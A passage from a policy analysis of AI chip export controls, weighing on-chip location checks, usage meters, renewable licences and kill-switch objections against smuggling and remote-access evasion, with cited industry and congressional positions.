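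NVIDIA's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account, but its 30 November announcement makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible. In September, CSET concluded that signal checks were also the cheapest of the permitted methods, according to Infobae.

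An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June called for an assessment of mechanisms that could detect whether someone had illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip. Detecting illegal access would take much more than finding the chip. Congress has mostly handled remote access separately, through the Remote Access Security Act and provisions in the AI Overwatch Act, another measure attached to the defence bill.

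### What the chip adds to a short rental

A function built into the chip keeps working when the customer changes. The location check works the same under a three-year lease as under a one-hour rental, and a meter keeps counting through every resale. This helps with subletting, because the meter still records work that a reseller leaves out of its accounts.

But the chip can't identify who is using it. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* describes an operator that rents a server to an authorised customer and later gives someone else access. The server hasn't moved, so it still passes the location check. The allegations about Speedmatrix and Alibaba raise the same difficulty. According to Tom's Hardware, Jensen Huang said NVIDIA had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but even a perfect count would not show whether a Chinese company was using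 them over the network.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. A provider can combine them by recording the meter readings whenever a tenant starts and stops. If three tenants rent the same 2,000 chips in one month, the provider can use the differences between readings to calculate how much computing each one did. The provider still has to establish who the tenants are, and if one sublets its time, the readings would not separate its computing from its subtenants'.

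A licensing authority could renew a provider's licences only if the provider had identified its large customers. This would give the authority leverage over a foreign provider that already had all the chips it needed. The Remote Access Rule offers little such leverage. But if licences lasted 30 days, a tenant could complete a 29-day training run between renewals. Shorter licences would close that gap but make late renewals more disruptive.

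### The dispute over hardware controls

NVIDIA argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a serious objection to renewable licences, because anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attack on the renewal system could stop legitimate data centres around the world. Requiring several organisations to sign each licence would reduce the first risk, and a long grace period would reduce the second.

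The objection has less force against a location check, because a wrong result leads to a question rather than a shutdown. Supporters also cite the bill's wording. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the act must not be read as requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a later law such as Foster's could require something similar.

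Both outsiders and the chips' owners may attack the checks. In October 2025 the academic paper "TEE.fail" showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the proofs of trustworthiness that Intel and AMD processors produce, and could undermine NVIDIA's protections too. A regulator should therefore treat a chip's signed answer as good but not conclusive evidence, and still make some unannounced visits.

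The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls signal-delay methods complex and often unreliable for finding precise locations. But a country-level check can tolerate a lot of imprecision, at least in Malaysia. The paper's stronger criticism is that a chip's location does not show who controls it. This is a reason to add identity checks, but not to drop location checks, because smuggling is also a problem.

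Foreign customers worry about surveillance too. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. CAIS Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips were, and that audits could protect offline sites. This answers the concern about location reasonably well, because a country or a distance reveals little about a customer's work. Utilisation readings are more sensitive because they could reveal when a developer had started a large training run. A location rule should not require them.

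Some buyers may choose other chips to avoid these checks, but Fleet Intelligence could also make American chips easier to buy. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin that the new export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia, and that his company would readily adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. BIS could openly offer faster licences to operators that pass regular location checks. A chip that stops working when Washington withholds a renewal would be much harder to sell, particularly to a government that expects a trade dispute.

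Chips already in use limit all four functions, though not equally. A software update could add location checks to many H100s that honest operators own, but smugglers would have no reason to install it. Ordinary monitoring already works on these chips. A secure meter, an expiring licence or a fixed set probably needs new hardware, which manufacturers would still have to design, test and sell. Even if Congress required linking limits in 2027, developers could keep training models for years on older clusters without them.
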